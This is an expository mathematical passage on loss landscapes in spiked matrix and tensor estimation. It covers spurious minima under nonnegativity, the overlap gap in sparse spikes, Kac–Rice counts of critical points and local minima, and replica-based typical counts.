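In clustering and image analysis, the factors often must have nonnegative entries. Projected gradient descent enforces this by setting negative entries to zero after each step. It often works about as well as ordinary gradient descent, but the landscape theorems do not carry over. Zhang (2026) proved in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* that the landscape of a rank-one problem stays benign under full observation, but that for every δ > 0 some measurements create a spurious local minimum. Raising the search rank does not remove it.

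Zhang's construction for n = 2 again has the truth at (1, 0). The spurious local minimum is at (0, α), on the boundary of the allowed region, with α² slightly smaller than δ. The measurements tilt the loss slightly, so that from this point it rises as x₁ increases and falls as x₁ decreases. Without the constraint, descent would move to negative x₁ and end at (−1, 0), which produces the same matrix as the truth. The constraint prevents that move, which makes the point a strict local minimum.

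For small δ this trap is shallow and narrow. Its loss is 1 − α⁴ times the loss at the origin, which at δ = 0.01 is lower by at most 0.01%. When x₂ is well below 1, the tilt pushes x₁ towards zero only in a strip along the boundary, with width proportional to δ, and x₁ grows everywhere else. Theorems that rely on the absence of bad minima fail even for small δ, although descent from a typical start behaves almost as before.

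When the true rank is two or more, spurious local minima can exist even if every entry is observed. One of Zhang's examples is a clustering problem with many points at one location and a single point at another. The correct clustering is obvious, but the loss has a spurious local minimum that misses the small cluster. Zhang suggests that successful clustering methods may depend on extra normalisation or balance conditions that exclude such cases.

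### Spikes with entries ±1

Community detection splits a network into two groups using noisy evidence about which pairs belong together. The spike is u = z/√n, where every entry of z is 1 or −1. Signs cannot change gradually, so the objective has no slope or curvature to test. The usual remedy is to replace each sign with a unit vector xᵢ in d dimensions and minimise −Σᵢⱼ Yᵢⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. Bhojanapalli and colleagues credit much of the inspiration for their proof to work by Bandeira, Boumal and Voroninski on this problem.

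A short calculation gives a noise level that the relaxation tolerates. Take Y = θuuᵀ + W as before, and let q be the average of zᵢzⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ over all pairs. It equals 1 when every xᵢ is zᵢ times one common vector, in which case the signs can be read off, and it is near 0 when the xᵢ carry no information. At a local minimum, the curvature cannot be negative in any direction. Draw a random Gaussian vector g and move each xᵢ along zᵢg, after removing the part of g that would change the length of xᵢ. This pushes all the xᵢ towards agreement with z. Averaging the curvature over g, and using the fact that the eigenvalues of W lie between about −2 and 2, gives

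θ(1 − q)(d − 2 − q) ≤ 4(d − 1).

Without noise the right-hand side would be zero, so for d ≥ 3 every local minimum would have q = 1. With noise and d = 10, no local minimum has q near 0 once θ exceeds 4.5, and at θ = 20 every local minimum has q of at least 0.75. These values do not depend on n. For n = 10,000 and θ = 20, each noise entry is typically five times as large as the corresponding signal entry. The bound is crude, since the top eigenvector starts to carry information at θ = 1, but it rules out uninformative minima at a constant signal strength. It gives no information for d = 2 and becomes stronger as d grows. McRae describes a similar benefit of extra dimensions in synchronization, the wider family of problems of recovering signs or rotations from noisy pairwise comparisons.

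### Sparse spikes and the overlap gap

A sparse spike has only a few non-zero entries. Suppose a fraction ρ of the entries of u are non-zero and all equal, and we search only over candidates of the same form. A candidate is then a choice of ρn coordinates, and its correlation with the spike is the fraction a of the spike's non-zero coordinates that it includes. A local search swaps a few coordinates at a time.

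Knowing that the spike is sparse makes recovery possible at much weaker signals, because there are fewer candidates for the noise to favour. The objective σᵀYσ is θa² plus a Gaussian term with variance 2/n. For small ρ there are about e^{ρn(1−a) ln(1/ρ)} candidates with overlap a, and the largest of that many Gaussian terms is about 2√(1 − a)·√(ρ ln(1/ρ)). If θ = c√(ρ ln(1/ρ)), the best objective at overlap a is therefore, in units of √(ρ ln(1/ρ)),

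ca² + 2√(1 − a).

An informative candidate has the highest objective once c exceeds 27/16, about 1.69. But for every such c, the expression first falls as the overlap a rises from zero, because the signal grows like a² while the choice of noise shrinks in proportion to a. At c = 4 it starts at 2.00, drops to 1.93 at a = 0.13 and climbs to 4.13 at a = 0.98. No candidate with an overlap between 0.07 and 0.20 reaches 1.95, but some with smaller and larger overlaps do.

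This is the overlap gap property, meaning that every candidate above a certain objective value has either a small or a large overlap with the spike, with none in between. A local search that accepts only improvements can never cross to the large-overlap side once it has climbed above 1.95 on the small-overlap side. The gap alone does not prove that a search from a random start climbs on the small-overlap side, but such a start has an overlap of about ρ, where the signal hardly guides the search.

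In the limit of very sparse spikes, the gap is present when θ = c√(ρ ln(1/ρ)) for any fixed c > 1.69. For ρ = 0.0001, the gap opens as soon as recovery becomes possible, at θ of about 0.05, while the top eigenvector is uninformative until θ = 1. The gap is much weaker for less sparse spikes. At ρ = 0.01, the same estimate, with the candidates counted exactly, gives a dip of only 1% at θ = 0.35 and none at θ = 0.8.

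## Average counts of local minima in the spiked tensor model

Nobody can list the critical points of the tensor loss, but we can calculate their average number over the noise. In *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, Ben Arous and colleagues found, for every k ≥ 3, how fast the average number of critical points, and of local minima, grows with n at each correlation m and each value of the loss. The calculation is easier to follow in terms of depth, x = −L, so deeper points have larger x.

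### The Kac–Rice formula

The method dates from the 1940s, when Mark Kac and Stephen Rice calculated the average number of zeros of a random function of one variable. Take a smooth function g and a thin horizontal strip of height ε around zero. Near a zero, the graph of g stays inside the strip over an interval of length ε/|g′|. Integrating |g′|/ε over all the points where g lies in the strip therefore adds exactly 1 for each zero, once ε is small. Averaging over the randomness of g turns the condition "g lies in the strip" into a probability density:

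average number of zeros = ∫ E[ |g′(y)| given g(y) = 0 ] · φ_y(0) dy,

where φ_y(0) is the density of g(y) at the value zero.

A critical point on the sphere is a zero of the gradient, which has n − 1 components. The determinant of the Hessian takes over the role of the slope, because it measures how much the gradient map stretches a small volume. The average number of critical points is

∫ E[ |det Hess(σ)| given grad(σ) = 0 ] · φ_σ(0) dσ,

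with the integral running over the sphere. To count only some critical points, such as local minima or points at a given depth, one inserts an indicator that equals 1 for those points and 0 for all others.

For decades researchers used the formula in a small, fixed number of dimensions, for example in signal processing and oceanography. Ben Arous, Bourgade and McKenna (2021), in *Landscape Complexity Beyond Invariance and the Elastic Manifold*, credit Yan Fyodorov with realizing in 2004 that it also works when the dimension grows. The Hessian is then a large random matrix, and random matrix theory gives the size of its determinant.

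### Noise without a spike

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý carried out the calculation rigorously in 2013 for λ = 0, a case that physicists call the spherical p-spin model and had studied with non-rigorous methods since the 1990s. Without a spike, all points on the sphere are statistically alike. Up to a scale factor, the Hessian of the loss at depth x is tI − W, where W is a GOE matrix of size n − 1 and

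t = x·√(2k/(k − 1)).

Its determinant is the product of the distances between t and the eigenvalues of W. The joint probability density of GOE eigenvalues already contains the product of the distances between all pairs of eigenvalues, which is the source of their repulsion. Multiplying it by the determinant gives the same kind of density for n eigenvalues, with t as the additional one. This leads to an identity due to Fyodorov, which Azaïs, Dalmao and De Castro (2026) restate in *Non-asymptotic Tail Bounds for the Kostlan–Shub–Smale Field*: the average determinant at t is an explicit multiple of the eigenvalue density of an n × n GOE matrix. Inserting the identity into the Kac–Rice formula gives, for every n,

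average number of critical points = 2√(2/k) · (k − 1)^{n/2} · E Σᵢ exp(−(k − 2)n·wᵢ²/(4k)),

where w₁, …, wₙ are the eigenvalues of an n × n GOE matrix. The term with wᵢ counts critical points for which t = wᵢ. At a local minimum t must exceed all the eigenvalues of W, so the average number of minima is the same expression with only the largest wᵢ in the sum.

For k = 2, the power and the exponentials all equal 1, so the formula gives 2n critical points, of which 2 are minima. This agrees with linear algebra, where the critical points are the eigenvectors ±vᵢ and the minima are ±v₁.

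For k = 3, the factor 2^{n/2} is about e^{0.347n}. The exponential is very small except at eigenvalues near zero, so nearly all critical points have a loss near zero, where the Hessian has about as many downward directions as upward ones. For minima, the largest eigenvalue is close to 2, so the exponential multiplies their count by about e^{−n/3}, leaving about e^{0.013n}. For n = 10,000, there are roughly 10^{1505} critical points and 10^{57} local minima, ignoring subexponential factors.

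### Value, slope and curvature with a spike

With a spike, the statistics of a point depend on its position only through its correlation m. Ben Arous and colleagues derive the joint distribution of the three quantities that the Kac–Rice formula needs:

- The depth is λm^k plus a Gaussian with variance 1/(2n).
- The gradient of the depth is kλm^{k−1}√(1 − m²) in the direction v towards the spike, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance k/(2n) in each of the n − 1 directions along the sphere.
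- The Hessian of the loss is a GOE matrix times √(k(k−1)/2), shifted upwards by kx, with the rank-one term along v.

The term kx comes from the curvature of the sphere. The depth is a polynomial in which every term has degree k, so its slope in the outward direction is k times its value. A path along the sphere bends inwards, against this slope, which adds kx to the upward curvature of the loss in every direction.

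At each point on the sphere, the gradient is independent of the depth because the noise has the same variance everywhere. A similar symmetry argument shows that the gradient is also independent of the Hessian. The average of the determinant therefore does not need to be conditioned on the gradient being zero, and the Kac–Rice integrand splits into separate factors.

### The complexity function

Each factor is exponential in n, so the average number of critical points with correlation near m and depth near x is e^{nS⋆(m,x)}, up to slower-growing factors. The exponent is

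S⋆(m,x) = ½(ln(k−1) + 1) + ½ln(1 − m²) − kλ²m^{2k−2}(1 − m²) − (x − λm^k)² + Φ(t).

The term ½ln(1 − m²) is the volume term. Points with correlation m form a sphere of radius √(1 − m²), whose area shrinks like (1 − m²)^{n/2} as m moves away from zero.

The next term comes from requiring the gradient to be zero. The signal has a slope of kλm^{k−1}√(1 − m²) towards the spike, which the noise must cancel. The noise's slope in that direction is Gaussian with variance k/(2n), so its probability density at the required value is e^{−nkλ²m^{2k−2}(1−m²)} times its density at zero.

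The term −(x − λm^k)² is the price of the depth. The signal supplies λm^k and the noise must supply the rest.

The last term is the determinant. Its logarithm, divided by n, tends to the average of ln|t − w| when w follows the semicircle:

Φ(t) = t²/4 − ½ for |t| ≤ 2, and t²/4 − ½ − ½∫₂^{|t|}√(y² − 4) dy for |t| > 2.

The rank-one term of the Hessian does not appear here because it noticeably changes only one of the n − 1 eigenvalues, and so only one factor of the determinant.

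The constant is the product of the scales of the other factors. The sphere has an area of about (2πe/n)^{n/2}, the gradient noise has a density of (n/(πk))^{n/2} at zero, and the scale of the Hessian contributes (k(k−1)/2)^{n/2}, which together give about (e(k−1))^{n/2}.

The table shows the terms and their totals for k = 3 and λ = 2.25 at the most common kind of critical point, the most common kind of local minimum, and the minimum next to the spike. The totals are sums of unrounded values.

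| Term | m = 0, x = 0 | m = 0, x = 1.155 | m = 0.983, x = 2.362 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Volume | 0 | 0 | −1.690 |
| Zero gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.483 |
| Depth | 0 | −1.333 | −0.051 |
| Determinant | −0.500 | 0.500 | 1.377 |
| S⋆ | 0.347 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

### Why the spike has no effect on the equator

The loss averaged over the noise is −λm^k, whose first and second derivatives at m = 0 are zero for k ≥ 3. Every term of S⋆ that contains λ also contains a power of m, so at m = 0 the exponent for critical points is the same as without a spike, for any constant λ. The rank-one term of the Hessian is also zero there, so the exponent for local minima is unchanged too.

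Ben Arous and colleagues contrast the spiked tensor model with benign problems such as matrix completion. They attribute the good behaviour of those problems to an average loss with no large regions where both the slope and some of the curvatures are small, which means that moderate noise cannot create new minima far from the true solution. In the tensor model, the noise alone determines where the minima on the equator are.

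### From critical points to local minima

To count only minima, one multiplies by the probability that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. This subtracts a penalty from the exponent:

S₀(m,x) = S⋆(m,x) − P(θ,t), with θ = √(2k(k−1))·λm^{k−2}(1 − m²).

Here θ is the strength of the rank-one term relative to the GOE matrix, as in the spiked matrix problem. The Hessian is positive definite when the largest eigenvalue of θvvᵀ + W lies below t, and the BBP transition determines where that eigenvalue normally lies.

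If t < 2, part of the semicircle lies above t. The probability that this part moves below t is only e^{−cn²}, so the penalty is infinite. For k = 3, this produces the cutoff at a loss of −1.155.

The penalty is zero when the largest eigenvalue is below t. This happens when t > 2 and either there is no outlier (θ ≤ 1) or the outlier, at θ + 1/θ, is below t.

In the remaining case, t lies between the edge of the semicircle and the outlier, and a minimum requires the outlier to be unusually low. That is a deviation of a single eigenvalue, with a probability of order e^{−nP}, and Ben Arous and colleagues take the exponent P from work by Mylène Maïda in 2007. At t = 2, where the minima are most numerous, it simplifies to

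P = θ²/4 − θ + ¾ + ½ln θ for θ > 1.

The penalty is zero at θ = 1 and grows slowly at first. It is about 0.001 at θ = 1.2 but 0.097 at θ = 2. For k = 3, the largest exponent for minima is 0.013, well below the penalty at θ = 2, so a rank-one term of that strength eliminates the minima.

### Three regimes of signal strength

Away from the equator, S⋆ falls below zero and stays negative until it reaches zero again at a single point closer to the spike. The correlation there satisfies

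m^{2k−4}(1 − m²) = 1/(2kλ²),

and the larger solution is the informative minimum. An exponent of exactly zero means that the average number of such points neither grows nor shrinks exponentially, which fits a single minimum.

Setting k = 2 in the equation gives m² = 1 − 1/θ², the squared correlation of the top eigenvector with the spike. For large λ, the noise has a slope of about √(k/2) along the sphere at the spike and the signal has a curvature of kλ, so the noise displaces the minimum by about √(k/2)/(kλ) = 1/(√(2k)·λ). For k = 3 and λ = 2.25 this gives 0.181, and the exact value of √(1 − m²) is 0.185, an angle of about 11 degrees.

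The left-hand side of the equation cannot exceed a certain maximum, so for weak signals there is no solution. The informative minimum appears at

λ_c = √( (k−1)^{k−1} / (2k(k−2)^{k−2}) ).

For k = 3, the minimum appears at λ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, where the correlation jumps to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. For k = 4, it appears at λ = 0.919 with correlation 0.816.

Below λ_c, every minimum is uninformative. The noise spreads the minima over a range of correlations m with the spike, but those near m = 0 are the most numerous and the deepest.

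Between λ_c and the statistical threshold, the informative minimum exists but is not yet the global minimum. For k = 3, it first appears at a loss of −1.155, the highest level at which minima occur. Ben Arous and colleagues use the average counts to estimate that this regime ends at λ of about 0.86, close to the exact threshold of 0.853.

At larger λ the informative minimum is the global one and soon becomes much deeper than the rest. At λ = 2.25 its loss is −2.362, slightly lower than the −2.25 that the signal alone produces at the spike, because it also fits some noise. Its smallest curvature is about 3.6, while the most numerous uninformative minima have directions with curvature close to zero. There are still about e^{0.013n} uninformative minima, and Ben Arous and colleagues expect them to trap descent.

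### The band around the equator

The uninformative minima are confined to a band around the equator, and a stronger signal makes the band narrower. On the side facing the spike, the rank-one term sets the boundary. A minimum survives until θ is about 1.5 for k = 3, and θ is close to √12·λm when m is small, so the boundary is at about

m ≈ 0.43/λ.

For general k, the boundary shrinks like λ^{−1/(k−2)}. For k = 4 it is about 0.60/√λ, so quadrupling λ halves it.

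For odd k, the formulas give a different boundary on the side facing away from the spike, where m is negative. There the rank-one term adds upward instead of downward curvature to the loss, so it cannot turn a minimum into a saddle. Only the slope of the signal limits the minima on this side. The noise must cancel that slope, which lowers the exponent by kλ²m^{2k−2}, and the boundary shrinks like λ^{−1/(k−1)}, more slowly than on the side facing the spike. For k = 3 it tends to 0.26/√λ. The same slope limits critical points of all types on both sides, but there are many more of these than minima, so their band is wider.

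The table gives the boundaries for k = 3, from numerical evaluation of the formulas.

| λ | Informative minimum | Uninformative minima | All critical points near the equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | m = 0.959 | −0.12 < m < 0.30 | −0.49 < m < 0.49 |
| 2.25 | m = 0.983 | −0.10 < m < 0.19 | −0.40 < m < 0.40 |
| 10 | m = 0.999 | −0.064 < m < 0.043 | −0.19 < m < 0.19 |
| 100 | m = 0.99998 or higher | −0.024 < m < 0.0043 | −0.058 < m < 0.058 |

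The minima near the edges of the band are "uninformative" only in a loose sense, because their correlation does not vanish as n grows. At λ = 1.5, for example, there are on average about e^{0.008n} minima with correlation near 0.25. However, these are exponentially rarer than the minima at m = 0.

At any constant λ the band has positive width, so for large n it contains a random start, whose correlation with the signal is of order n^{−1/2}. The number of minima on the equator does not fall as λ grows. A signal of constant strength therefore never removes every bad minimum, whereas a small enough restricted isometry constant does so in matrix sensing.

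### An average is not a typical case

The average count is more reliable when it is small than when it is large. By Markov's inequality, if the average number of minima in a region is e^{−cn}, then the probability that the region contains a minimum is at most e^{−cn}. This proves that the gap between the band and the informative minimum exists in almost every data set.

A large average does not guarantee that most data sets have local minima. Suppose the noise produced e^{0.02n} minima with probability e^{−0.01n} and none otherwise. The average would be e^{0.01n}, although almost every data set would have no minima. In 2015, Eliran Subag ruled this out for noise without a spike by showing that the average of the squared count is close to the square of the average. Ben Arous and colleagues left the spiked case open. They expected the qualitative picture to hold, although typical and average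 counts do differ in some parts of the spiked landscape.

### Finite dimensions

The exponent also greatly underestimates the number of minima at the sizes that simulations use. For k = 3 and n = 100, e^{0.013n} is about 4, while the exact noise-only formula, evaluated with the known distribution of the largest GOE eigenvalue, gives roughly 200. The difference arises because that eigenvalue tends to lie slightly below 2, and the formula gives extra weight to the cases where it is unusually low. The resulting correction grows roughly like e^{0.36√n}, which exceeds e^{0.013n} until n reaches about 750. The correction is less important for critical points of all types. At n = 100 the exponent gives 1.1 × 10^{15}, and the exact formula gives about 32 times as many.

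In June 2026, Azaïs and colleagues published bounds that hold for every dimension from three upwards, again for noise without a spike. Their upper bound on the average number of minima at or below any given loss is the average number of critical points there, for which they give a finite closed-form sum. They also use this sum to bound the error of maximum likelihood at finite n.

Azaïs and colleagues prove a matching lower bound only for minima at least eight times as deep as the level where minima first become common. For k = 3 that means a loss below about −9.2, whereas the deepest minima that noise normally produces lie at −1.172. At −9.2 the average number of minima is of order e^{−82n}, so the two-sided bound covers events that practically never happen. They leave the range in between, which contains essentially all the minima that occur in practice, as an open problem.

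No finite-n bounds of this kind exist yet for the model with a spike. The rank-one term breaks the symmetry behind Fyodorov's identity, so the determinant no longer reduces to an eigenvalue density. According to Azaïs and colleagues, Vanessa Piccolo extended the method in 2023 to calculate average counts in the large-n limit for any fixed number of spikes, which may enter through tensors of different orders.

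### Minima and their basins

Counting minima gives each one the same weight, whether descent reaches it from a large part of the sphere or from almost nowhere. To know where descent ends, one also needs the size of each minimum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which descent leads to it. The Kac–Rice formula can't be used to compute these sizes because basins depend on whole descent paths, and the formula uses only the value, slope and curvature of the loss at single points.

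We cannot tell from the counts whether the basins are large. There are exponentially many uninformative minima and a random start lies among them, which suggests that descent gets stuck. But the saddles on the equator outnumber these minima by a factor of e^{n/3}, and the most common minima have almost flat directions, so a small additional slope may be enough to let descent escape. Ben Arous and colleagues accordingly call their discussion of algorithms heuristic.

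## Typical counts, and how the form of the signal changes them

The average number of local minima over the noise can be far larger than the number in almost every data set. Suppose the number is e^{nY}, where Y varies between data sets as a Gaussian with mean 0.01 and variance 0.02/n. At n = 1,000, a typical data set has about e^{10} ≈ 22,000 minima, but the average is e^{20}, about 485 million. Half of that average comes from data sets with Y above 0.03, which occur about four times in a million. Averaging the counts from a thousand simulated data sets would therefore almost certainly give a number far below the true average.

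*High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) works out the general version of this example. The count varies enormously between data sets, but its logarithm divided by n settles to one value, the typical exponent, as n grows. Because the logarithm is concave, the exponent of the average count is an upper bound on the typical exponent.

### Where the two counts agree

For pure noise, the typical number of minima agrees with the average. Subag proved this in 2015 by counting pairs of minima. The squared count is the number of ordered pairs, and a Kac–Rice formula for two points gives the average number of pairs. Most of this average comes from nearly perpendicular pairs, because a high-dimensional sphere has the most room for them. The noise around one member of such a pair is almost independent of the noise around the other, so the average number of pairs is close to the square of the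 average number of minima. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of minima is therefore rarely far from its average.

With a spike, the argument still works on the equator but fails elsewhere. Two unrelated points that both have correlation m with the spike have an overlap (inner product) of m² with each other. The noise at the two points is therefore correlated, so a fluctuation that helps create a minimum at one point also helps create one at the other.

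One of these shared fluctuations is the component of the noise along the table u^{⊗k}. If that component equals ε, which has probability about e^{−nε²}, the data look exactly as if the signal strength were λ + ε. If the typical exponent at some correlation and loss changes at rate s as λ grows, a small ε multiplies the count by about e^{nsε}. Weighted by its probability, this factor becomes e^{n(sε − ε²)}, which is largest at ε = s/2, so data sets with ε near s/2 contribute exponentially more to the average than ordinary ones do. On the equator the count does not depend on λ, so s is zero and this effect disappears.

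Ros and colleagues calculated both exponents and found that they coincide on the equator but generally differ elsewhere. For k = 3 and λ = 0.8, their formulas give an average exponent of about 0.0003 and a typical exponent of about −0.001 for minima at correlation 0.5. There are exponentially many such minima on average, but almost no data set contains any. The bad minima around a random start lie near the equator, where the two exponents agree, so they are not an artefact of averaging.

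### The replicated Kac–Rice method

The Kac–Rice formula gives averages of counts, whereas the typical exponent requires the average of a logarithm. Ros and colleagues connect the two through an identity known as the replica trick:

ln N = lim (N^ℓ − 1)/ℓ as ℓ → 0.

In the example above, the average of the ℓ-th power of the count is e^{n(0.01ℓ + 0.01ℓ²)}. Dividing the exponent by nℓ gives 0.01 + 0.01ℓ. This equals 0.02, the exponent of the average, at ℓ = 1, and it falls to the typical value of 0.01 as ℓ goes to zero. For the tensor model, the calculation has five steps:

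1. For a whole number ℓ, N^ℓ is the number of ways to pick ℓ critical points, with repetition, that all have the same correlation m and the same loss. A Kac–Rice formula for ℓ points gives its average.
2. The joint distribution of the slopes, losses and Hessians at these points depends only on m and on the overlaps between the points. The integral over all positions therefore reduces to an integral over the overlaps. Its three factors are the volume of the arrangements, the probability density of zero slope and the required loss at every point, and the average product of the determinants.
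3. The Hessians at different points are correlated, but their eigenvalue histograms barely fluctuate, so to leading order the average product of the determinants is the product of their averages.
4. The overlaps between all pairs of points are set to a common value q. This assumption is called replica symmetry. The volume alone favours q = m², the overlap of unrelated points, but the density of zero slope shifts q away from it.
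5. The resulting formula, derived for whole numbers, is extended to fractional ℓ, and ℓ goes to zero. The value of q is the one at which the exponent is stationary.

Determining whether the critical points are stable requires a separate calculation. At a typical critical point the Hessian is still a shifted GOE matrix, but the other critical points nearby change a few of its rows and columns. Together with the rank-one term from the spike, these changes can push one eigenvalue out of the semicircle. Ros and colleagues find this eigenvalue by solving a cubic equation and discard the points where it is negative.

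Suppose the signal contributes −(r/j)m^j to the loss, where j is the order of the signal and k is the order of the noise. For the spiked tensor, j = k and r = kλ. At a point with correlation m, the signal affects the slope only through r·m^{j−1}, its pull towards the spike. A critical point for a signal of order j is therefore also a critical point for a linear signal of strength r·m^{j−1}, with a different loss. Solving the linear case gives the positions and numbers of critical points for all j, and only their stability must be worked out separately for each j.

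### What is still unproved

Steps 4 and 5 are the weak points. A function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between, and *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) notes that the continuation to ℓ = 0 is not allowed a priori. The identity also requires ℓ to go to zero at fixed n, whereas the calculation takes n to infinity first.

The trick's answer depends heavily on the assumption about overlaps. Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, recalls that David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied the trick to a model of disordered magnets in 1975. They assumed replica symmetry and obtained a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible in their model. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi proposed a different pattern of overlaps. Mathematicians proved Parisi's formula more than twenty years later, by other means.

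Ros and colleagues expected replica symmetry to be accurate for their counts, because describing the model's deepest minima requires only the simplest departure from replica symmetry. They also expected a rigorous version soon, but there was still none in 2026. Piccolo (2026), in *Topological Complexity of Spiked Random Polynomials and Finite-Rank Spherical Integrals*, describes the approach as non-rigorous but exact. *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems* (2026) applies the same approach to systems whose parts influence one another asymmetrically, and again assumes replica symmetry.

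### Where the older replica method fails

Physicists had earlier counted minima with replicas but without the Kac–Rice formula. They calculated the model's free energy at low temperature and varied a parameter that acts as an effective temperature to select minima at higher and higher losses. This method locates the global minimum correctly, but Ros and colleagues found two kinds of error in its counts of higher minima, both in the model with k = 4 and j = 2.

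At r = 0.9, the two methods agree only for losses below about −1.245. At higher losses, the most numerous minima are about to become unstable, with directions of almost zero curvature, and lie at the edge of the range of correlations where minima exist. The older method looks inside this range for a correlation at which the count is stationary. The points it finds have a non-zero slope towards the spike, so they are not minima.

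At r = 3, the older method is wrong at losses below about −1.255. At a loss of −1.266, for example, the most numerous minima have a correlation of about 0.18 with the spike, and each has exactly one flat direction. The older method misses these and gives the number of minima on the equator, which is smaller. Someone relying on it would conclude that all the bad minima at this loss are perpendicular to the spike, when most of them have some correlation with it.

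### Three kinds of signal

A signal's effect on the landscape depends mainly on its slope and curvature at the equator, m = 0, where most of the minima created by the noise lie. The slope is r·m^{j−1} and the curvature term is r(j−1)m^{j−2}. At the equator, a linear signal (j = 1) has a slope, a quadratic one (j = 2) has only curvature, and signals of order three or higher have neither.

With noise alone, the lowest loss at correlation m rises like Cm²/2 for small m, with C ≈ 0.730 for k = 3. A linear signal lowers the loss in proportion to m, so it moves the global minimum off the equator (m = 0) however weak it is. A quadratic signal lowers the loss by rm²/2, so it moves the global minimum off the equator once r exceeds C. A higher-order signal always lowers the loss by less than Cm²/2 near the equator, so the global minimum can leave the equator only by jumping to a distant point.

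The table gives the transitions for k = 3, in terms of r.

| Signal order | Global minimum leaves the equator | Informative minimum becomes isolated | Last uninformative minima vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = 1 | any r > 0 | 1.225 | 1.225 |
| j = 2 | 0.730 | 1.732 | 2.06 |
| j = 3 | 2.559 | 2.449 | never |

The middle column follows from the shortcut for critical points. With a linear signal, the informative minimum becomes isolated at r = 1.225, where its correlation is 0.707. A signal of order j must have the same pull at that correlation, so r·0.707^{j−1} = 1.225, which gives r = 1.732 for j = 2 and r = 2.449 for j = 3.

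With a linear signal, the whole band of minima moves towards the spike as r grows. At r = 0.21, the band spans correlations with the spike from 0.01 to 0.30, with the most numerous minima at 0.16 and the deepest at 0.26. The band first widens, then narrows, and shrinks to a single point at r = 1.225. For larger r, the landscape has only one minimum.

A quadratic signal has zero gradient on the equator, so the positions of the critical points there depend only on the noise. As r grows, minima away from the equator become deeper than those on it. At r ≈ 1.55 the band splits into three, one on the equator and one towards each of u and −u, because a quadratic signal is the same for u and −u. At r = 1.732 the two outer bands shrink to isolated minima. The equatorial band remains, but the signal adds negative curvature r towards the spike at every point in it.

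The BBP transition determines when that curvature destroys the equatorial minima. Relative to the GOE part of the Hessian, the rank-one term has strength θ = r/√3 for k = 3. The most numerous minima on the equator have almost flat directions, so they become saddles as soon as θ passes 1, at r = 1.732. For a quadratic signal, the outer bands collapse at the same threshold, r = √(k(k−1)/2), for every k. The deepest equatorial minima, at a loss of −1.172, have slightly more curvature in their flattest directions. They survive until θ + 1/θ reaches 2.03, at r ≈ 2.06. For k = 4 the corresponding value of r is 3.21.

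Uninformative minima therefore vanish at a constant signal strength, but only after the informative minima have become global and isolated. Between signal strengths of 1.732 and 2.06, the landscape has two informative minima and exponentially many uninformative ones. Physicists have derived equations for gradient flow in the closely related problem of recovering a spike from a matrix and a tensor together.

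For higher-order signals, as in the spiked tensor, the minima on the equator persist unchanged at every finite r and remain the most numerous. As r grows, the band around them widens and then narrows, but it never disappears. For k = j = 3, the band is widest at r = 2.449, where the informative minimum separates from it.

The landscape near the spike also depends on the order of the noise. With k = 4 and j = 3, the global minimum jumps to a correlation of about 0.61 at r = 2.256, but other local minima still surround it. The band splits at r ≈ 2.89, and the global minimum becomes isolated only at r = 3. With k = 8 and j = 3, the corresponding values are 1.594 and 5.715, so the region around the global minimum is rugged over a wide range of signal strengths. Descent started in that region could get stuck in a minimum that is suboptimal but still informative.

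### When maximum likelihood starts to work

The spiked tensor with k = j = 3 avoids this complication, because the informative minimum is already isolated when it becomes the global one. In terms of λ = r/3, the informative minimum becomes isolated at λ ≈ 0.816, the λ_c of the average count, and global at λ ≈ 0.853. Maximum likelihood returns the global minimum, so it recovers the spike only above λ ≈ 0.853. Average counts are enough to locate both transitions, because the average and typical exponents coincide at the informative minimum and on the equator, where the deepest of the other minima lie.

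Ros and colleagues relate the two thresholds for the spiked tensor, 0.816 and 0.853, to the pure-noise model at non-zero temperature, where a point σ has probability proportional to e^{−βnL(σ)}. This model has two transitions as β grows. At β_d ≈ 1.633, the typical points split into exponentially many separate regions, and Langevin dynamics can no longer explore all of them. At β_s ≈ 1.706, a few of the deepest regions come to hold most of the probability. The spiked tensor thresholds are half these values.

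For a spike drawn uniformly from the sphere, Bayes' rule gives each candidate σ a probability proportional to e^{−2λnL(σ)}, so the posterior is the model's distribution at β = 2λ. The spike becomes detectable when the posterior gives it more weight than the regions created by noise, which happens at 2λ = β_s. For the sphere, the λ at which this transition occurs does not depend on temperature, so maximum likelihood (β = ∞) starts to work at the same λ. Ros and colleagues point out that this independence does not hold for spikes in general.

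Ros and colleagues expect, from the structure of the landscape, that descent from a random start will stay near the most numerous equatorial minima, and so miss the global minimum, for every λ that does not grow with n. Their argument assumes that descent behaves near the equator as it does without a spike, and counting minima cannot establish this. For λ above 0.853, they expect descent to reach the global minimum quickly if it starts with enough correlation with the spike.

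### A constant number of deep minima

An exponent of zero is compatible with a single informative minimum or with a number that grows like a power of n. *Sharp Complexity Asymptotics and Topological Trivialization for the (p,k) Spiked Tensor Model* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Li, 2021) settles which holds for strong signals. Its model allows noise and signal to have different orders, and its signal strengths are √2 times the r used here. At losses near that of the global minimum, the average number of critical points tends to a constant as n grows. Saddles are exponentially rarer there than minima, and the constant approaches 1 as the signal grows.

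The same work proves part of the picture that Ros and colleagues had derived with replicas. For k ≥ 3 and a sufficiently strong signal of any order, the correlation of the global minimum solves

m^{2j−4}(1 − m²) = k/(2r²),

and its loss tends to −(r/j)m^j − √(k(1 − m²)/2).

Average counts are enough here because the proof uses them only below this loss. There they are exponentially small, so by Markov's inequality almost every data set has no lower minimum. A separate argument finds a point that reaches this loss. For k = 3, the proof's condition corresponds numerically to r above 1.225, 1.732 and 2.559 for j = 1, 2 and 3. For j = 2 and 3, uninformative minima still exist just above these values, so the theorem identifies the best minimum but does not show that descent will find it.

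### Several spikes

Many problems have more than one hidden direction. Piccolo calculates average counts for a fixed number of perpendicular spikes, each with its own strength and a signal of order at least three. With two spikes and k = j = 3, informative critical points appear next to each spike when its own strength exceeds 0.816, just as they would if the other spike were absent. Critical points correlated with both spikes appear when

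1/λ₁² + 1/λ₂² ≤ 1.5.

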